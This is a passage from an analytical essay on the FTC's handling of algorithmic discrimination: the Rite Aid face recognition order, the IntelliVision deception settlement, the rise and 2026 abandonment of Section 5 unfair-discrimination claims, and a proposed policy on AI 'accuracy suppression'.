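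Some lawyers saw the Rite Aid case as the first of its kind. Mondaq's *FTC Targets Algorithmic Discrimination in Settlement with Rite Aid* called it the agency's first enforcement action for "algorithmic unfairness", meaning the allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Cybersecurity Law Report's *FTC’s Rite Aid Order* also dated the start of the FTC's regulation of "AI fairness" to this case. These descriptions are fair if they mean the first case in which the FTC treated an algorithm's unequal errors as part of an unfair practice, but the FTC did not charge discrimination as a violation in itself.

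Several readers blurred this distinction. The FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable precautions, but DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) described technology that "produced biased and inaccurate results in contravention of the FTC Act", as if the results were the violation. EPIC, which had overstated the legal force of Jillson's post in 2021, put "discriminatory use" in its headline.

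### Did the post lead to the case?

Neither the FTC's allegations about face recognition nor the main terms of the order mention Jillson's post. This is only weak evidence that the post didn't influence the case, since a complaint must set out facts and law but needn't cite staff guidance. A citation in Bedoya's statement would also be weak evidence of influence, because he was explaining his vote after the staff had built the case and negotiated the settlement.

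In May 2023, the FTC cited the post in two footnotes to its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, which covers faces, fingerprints, voices and other bodily data. One footnote lists the post among earlier publications that the new guidance "builds on". The other cites it, together with a 2022 complaint against a car dealer, to support the claim that some discriminatory practices can be unfair. The Commission thus took up a staff attorney's position in a document of its own, although that document isn't binding either. The citations show that the drafters knew the post and found it useful, but the Commission might well have issued much the same statement without it.

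Lawyers had good reason to treat the 2023 statement as the closer precursor to the Rite Aid case, since it concerned the same technology and the FTC issued it only seven months earlier. In *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork*, Steptoe expected enforcement to follow the statement, and Perkins Coie later listed it among the warnings that preceded the settlement. The FTC's press release on Rite Aid also mentioned a warning on biometric information from "earlier this year".

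The contents are also closer to the Rite Aid case than Jillson's post is. The Commission listed failures that could make the use of biometric technology unfair, including failing to assess foreseeable harms, address known risks, oversee vendors, train staff and monitor the technology. Nearly all of these reappear in the facial recognition allegations against Rite Aid. Jillson covered testing and data but gave no advice on training staff. The Commission also explained how errors that affect some groups more than others fit the unfairness test. It wrote that a practice "need not be equally likely to harm all consumers", and that it would judge precautions from the standpoint of the groups most at risk.

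*Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), on the policy statement, describes a case much like those at Rite Aid. A skating rink in Detroit turned away a teenage girl because a face recognition system matched her, with 97% confidence, to someone who had been in a fight there. She had never been to the rink before. Printing the confidence scores on Rite Aid's alerts would have helped its staff, but a match with a high score can evidently be wrong too.

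The policy statement can't have prompted the Rite Aid investigation. The FTC was already demanding documents from the company in December 2022, five months before the statement came out. Staff may instead have drafted the statement with Rite Aid in mind. Neither the statement nor Jillson's post could have changed what the company did in its stores, because Rite Aid had stopped using the technology before either appeared. According to the FTC, it stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

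### The order after Rite Aid's bankruptcies

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the FTC sued. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but regulators enforcing the law are exempt. According to the FTC, a federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, and on 5 March the Commission replaced its 2010 order with the new terms.

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The ban on face recognition would have lasted until early 2029, so the company never tested a new system under the order's requirements, which Bedoya had called a baseline. The order also binds Rite Aid's successors, but a chain that only bought some of its stores or prescription files is probably not a successor.

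### IntelliVision

IntelliVision, based in San Jose, sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart home panel, which people could open by scanning their faces. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out three counts of deception, covering these claims:

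| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Its algorithms were not among the 100 best in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus variants made from those images |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed substantially by race and sex |
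| Photos and videos could not fool it | The company lacked adequate evidence |

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. For 20 years it may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across groups. It also may not claim accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It must document those tests, including any results that contradict its claims. The Commission made the order final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

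Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, had joined the unanimous vote in December to accept the settlement but wrote separately about the word "bias". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) refused to define it as unequal error rates. He thought the developers' intentions or diligence might also matter, and that some disparities might reflect real differences. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. In practice, a company held to that standard can hardly ever claim "zero bias" safely. Calo had similarly argued in 2021 that the FTC could judge a company's claims without choosing a measure of fairness.

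The IntelliVision case closely resembles Jillson's example of a developer who promises "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from an algorithm whose training data lacked diversity. In both, a seller makes an absolute promise that its evidence doesn't support. IntelliVision had advertised the diversity of its data as a guarantee against bias. But the similarity doesn't show that the post caused the case. Ferguson relied on FTC policy statements from the 1980s on deception and advertising, and the FTC had also warned against unsupported claims that a technology is unbiased in its 2023 biometric statement.

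In the hiring case, the FTC would also find it harder to show that the developer's promise was false. A face match is either right or wrong, and NIST's tests let the FTC compare IntelliVision's error rates across groups, but an employer has no comparable record of who should have got the job. The developer would still need evidence for its promise.

The IntelliVision order is much narrower than Rite Aid's. It doesn't require the company to delete its models or make their error rates equal across demographic groups. IntelliVision may keep selling the same software as long as it stops making claims it can't support.

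## The dispute over whether the FTC Act forbids discrimination

Jillson's boldest claim was that Section 5 covers "racially biased algorithms". Rite Aid and IntelliVision did not test it, because the FTC did not charge discrimination as an unfair practice in itself in either case. The FTC did bring that charge in four cases between 2022 and 2024, three of them against car dealers, but it disowned the theory in August 2026, before any court had ruled on it.

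### From Bronx Honda to the post

Rohit Chopra made the argument before Jillson did. In May 2020 he wrote a separate statement on Bronx Honda, the FTC lending case that Jillson later used as her closing example. He argued that direct evidence of discriminatory intent is hard to find, so looking for disparate impact is "critical", and that the FTC "should make use of its unfairness authority to tackle discriminatory algorithms". That October he told a fair-housing conference that Section 5 could be a "gap-filler", because laws such as ECOA and the Fair Housing Act each cover one sector. Both remarks appear in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the August 2026 document in which the agency gave up the theory.

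Chopra was telling his colleagues what the FTC should do, while Jillson was telling companies what the law already covered. When she wrote her post, the FTC had never brought an unfair-discrimination claim.

The FTC cited Jillson's post in its 2023 biometric policy statement to support the theory that the FTC Act forbids discrimination, but it left the post out of its 2026 history of that theory.

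### Four cases and no ruling

The first attempt failed in March 2022, when the four commissioners then in office split evenly over whether to add an unfair-discrimination claim to a settlement with the car dealer Napleton. By October the Commission had a fifth member, and a majority added such a claim to its settlement with Passport, which the FTC accused of charging Black and Latino customers more than similar white ones.

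| Date | Company | Unfair-discrimination claim? | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Napleton | No | Commissioners deadlocked |
| October 2022 | Passport | Yes | Two commissioners dissented from the claim |
| October 2023 | Rhinelander Auto Center | Yes | Only the theory's three supporters in office |
| January 2024 | FloatMe | Yes | Only the theory's three supporters in office |
| 15 August 2024 | Coulter | Yes | Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the claim |
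| 16 August 2024 | Asbury | No | Company refused to settle |

Commissioner Noah Phillips, one of the two dissenters in Passport, wrote that the claim covered no conduct and provided no relief beyond the conventional claims beside it. In his view, it only announced that the FTC had expanded its powers. Holyoak called the claim in Coulter "superfluous" because the ECOA claim covered the same conduct. They were right about the two cases, but both involved car loans, which ECOA already covers, so we can learn little from them about Jillson's sentence. The theory would have mattered most for an algorithm outside credit, housing and employment, and neither case involved one.

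The day after Coulter, the FTC brought a complaint against Asbury, another dealer, on what Ferguson called "substantively identical" facts, but left out the unfair-discrimination claim. Asbury was going to fight the case, and Ferguson inferred that the majority did not want a judge to examine its theory. His inference is persuasive, though the majority might instead have wanted to keep a contested case simple. In July 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commissioners explained that they had also dropped the ECOA discrimination claim against Asbury because they had no evidence of intent.

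### The case for the theory and the case against

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) gives a short version of the case for the theory. People who lose a home or a job through a biased algorithm suffer a substantial injury, and they can't reasonably avoid it because they don't choose the software that screens them. EPIC also wrote that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs the harm. The first two steps are sound for housing and jobs, but EPIC asserted the third without weighing any benefits against the harm. Supporters can add that Congress used general words so that the FTC could deal with practices nobody had foreseen. Even when it disowned the theory, the FTC called Section 5 a flexible provision that has let it adapt to new technologies.

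The argument that the FTC Act does not forbid discrimination starts with the Act's wording. When Congress bans discrimination, it normally uses the word, as it did in ECOA and the Civil Rights Act, and specifies whom the ban protects and where it applies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for example, forbids religious discrimination by employers, but Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, does not cover religion. Section 5 of the FTC Act names no protected groups or sectors. It also lacks the usual defence to a disparate-impact claim, which lets a company keep a neutral practice that serves a legitimate need unless a less discriminatory one would serve it too. Ferguson wrote that the theory would mean Congress passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938 and nobody noticed until 2022. Courts expect clear language before they accept that an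 agency has such sweeping power.

The hardest problem for the theory, it seems to me, is that Section 5 gives no way to tell which traits make unequal treatment unfair, and EPIC did not address it. Supporters could answer that the unfairness test needs no list of groups, since it depends on how badly people are hurt, not on who they are. But customers often pay different prices for the same car, and whoever pays more loses the same money whatever the reason. If only some of these differences are unfair, it must be because of race or some other trait, so a list is still needed.

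The Passport and Coulter majorities made things worse by treating the unequal prices themselves as the unfair practice. A company can hardly prove that a disparity has benefits, so it could almost never win on the last part of the test. Phillips and Holyoak objected that the FTC had to identify the policy behind the disparity. The FTC could have challenged, for example, a rule that let salespeople set loan mark-ups as they liked, and weighed that rule's benefits against its harm. That would have answered this objection but not the one about which groups count.

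Several of these arguments apply only to disparate impact. Jillson's example of an advertising model that picks its audience by race and sex involves a deliberate practice that the FTC could identify. To oppose a claim like that, opponents have to rely on the argument that the FTC Act doesn't specify which groups it protects or which sectors it covers.

### The ruling against the CFPB

The nearest thing to a court test involved the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces a ban on unfair practices in consumer finance. Congress modelled the ban's wording on Section 5. In 2022 the CFPB announced that discrimination could be unfair under that law, even where ECOA didn't apply. A federal district court in Texas rejected this in 2023, in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*. It reasoned that Congress had given the agency power over discrimination in specific areas, and would not have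 added a much broader power without defining protected groups or defences. The CFPB appealed, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that it agreed to drop the appeal in April 2025, after the change of administration.

The reasoning applies easily to the FTC, which also enforces ECOA alongside a general ban on unfairness. But it is one district court's view, and no appeals court has reviewed it. In 2026 the FTC relied on the ruling while dismissing district court decisions that had allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, partly because, it said, such decisions "do not bind anyone" except the parties. It had a better reason to discount the ECOA decisions: none of them had applied the Supreme Court's current test.

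### The policy statement of 7 August 2026

Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two commissioners left, adopted the new policy 2-0. The FTC will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any statute. It will also not bring discrimination claims under Section 5, even if the discrimination is intentional.

The commissioners argued that Congress never authorised disparate-impact claims, and that such claims are bad policy and contrary to an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to move away from them. They considered either reason sufficient for ending the claims. In their view, almost every business practice affects some groups more than others, so a company that fears liability will start balancing its results by race, which is itself discrimination. They also criticised a common statistical method for estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses.

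Their argument about ECOA depends on a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Inclusive Communities*. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because that law refers to the consequences of an action, forbidding people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant", which the FTC reads as covering only intentional discrimination. The Justice Department and the CFPB reached the same conclusion earlier in 2026, but opponents are challenging the CFPB's rule in court, so the question is still open. In the meantime, without evidence of intent, the FTC would not bring the case K&L Gates imagined in 2021, against a lender whose algorithm rejects people from mostly minority zip codes.

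The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA, including cases where a lender uses a neutral policy to hide it. The FTC also announced that it had reviewed past decisions based on statistical evidence of disparate impact and agreed to modify "certain compliance-related obligations" in old settlements for Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter.

The policy doesn't bind the FTC, so a future Commission could revive the theory, although it would face the same objections in court.

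### Could the FTC still bring the Rite Aid case?

The commissioners did not mention Rite Aid, and the legal theory in that case still stands, at least formally, because the charge that the company was careless about false matches did not depend on race. Rite Aid's settlement is also absent from the list of changed settlements, though the company had little reason to ask for a change once its stores had closed.

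The FTC would probably bring the case differently today. The 2023 complaint and order both dealt with unequal error rates, but the current commissioners object to judging companies by racial differences in outcomes. They could still treat a high error rate for Black customers as evidence of a faulty product, though they have given companies little reason to expect that they will.

The law firm Husch Blackwell advises companies to keep testing anyway. It pointed out in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) that courts still accept statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and that states and private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under other laws.

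The advocacy group Free Press attacked the policy in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. It argued that most algorithms aren't designed to discriminate, so a rule against only intentional discrimination will miss most of the harm they do. This is a good argument for a disparate-impact law, but it doesn't show that Section 5 is one. Free Press also insisted that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but it did not answer the FTC's reading of the text.

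### Bias correction as deception

Five weeks earlier, on 1 July 2026, the same two commissioners had proposed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which correcting an algorithm's bias could itself break the law. The proposal followed President Trump's December 2025 order that the FTC address state laws requiring changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

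The proposal applies the deception test. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answer they can, and users believe them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC cited data suggesting that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. If a company steers its system towards a goal that users neither asked for nor expect, the FTC thinks it is probably misleading them about something that matters. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that this holds even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. A prominent disclosure might protect the company, but a line in the terms of service would not. Ordinary "hallucinations", which are false statements caused by a system's technical limits, generally don't count as deception.

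The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI law, which in its view pushes developers to alter outputs to avoid liability for their customers' discrimination. The FTC argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. Jillson had warned in 2021 that a biased algorithm could violate Section 5. Under the proposal, a company could violate the same section by correcting a biased algorithm without disclosing the change, if the correction made the answers less accurate.

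#### Does correcting bias make a system less accurate?

Changing a model to comply with anti-discrimination law often makes it more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, cited a genetic risk tool that works less well for patients who aren't white because most of its data came from white people. Better data would make the tool both fairer and more accurate. But the attorneys general went too far in claiming that such changes never reduce accuracy. A lender's model might predict repayment slightly better by using a stand-in for race, and a disparate-impact law could require the lender to remove it.

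Even then, it isn't clear who has been deceived. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) argued that people expect AI tools to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law, and EPIC and the attorneys general made the same point. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) complained that the FTC had not cited anyone whom a company deceived by obeying a civil-rights law. It gave the hypothetical example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. Under the FTC's reasoning, it wrote, a company that tried to fix this could be guilty of deception. The customer for such a system is usually a landlord, who also has to obey fair-housing law and would probably not be surprised by the fix.

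The FTC's theory is more plausible for chatbots. Someone who asks a factual question and gets an answer the developer has deliberately made false has a reasonable complaint. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, agreed with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

But chatbots raise the most serious free-speech problem. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three digital-rights groups argued that developers can't build a useful chatbot without choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no neutral version to return to. They compared the proposal to a federal agency policing newspapers for undisclosed ideological aims. They also thought the FTC had taken sides, since it warned against correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared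 the FTC's worry about state laws but urged restraint about the agency's own powers.

The critics have the better argument on state law. The ACLU wrote that courts decide whether a federal law overrides a state law by examining the particular conflict, and don't simply accept an agency's opinion. The proposal could still affect companies before any court reviews it. The Lawyers' Committee feared that companies would cut back on civil-rights compliance to avoid trouble with the FTC.

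#### The post in the public comments

The Federal Register still listed the policy as a proposal at the end of August 2026. Comments had closed on 31 July, and at least one, from EPIC, cited Jillson's post. EPIC cited it in a footnote with the Passport and Rite Aid complaints to support its claim that the FTC had repeatedly used its powers against discriminatory business practices, and linked to a copy on another organisation's website. Only the Passport complaint fits that claim exactly, since the Rite Aid case was about careless use of technology and the post was advice. The ACLU and the attorneys general opposed the proposal without citing the post, and the Lawyers' Committee relied on the 2023 biometric statement and the Rite Aid case as evidence of the FTC's earlier views.
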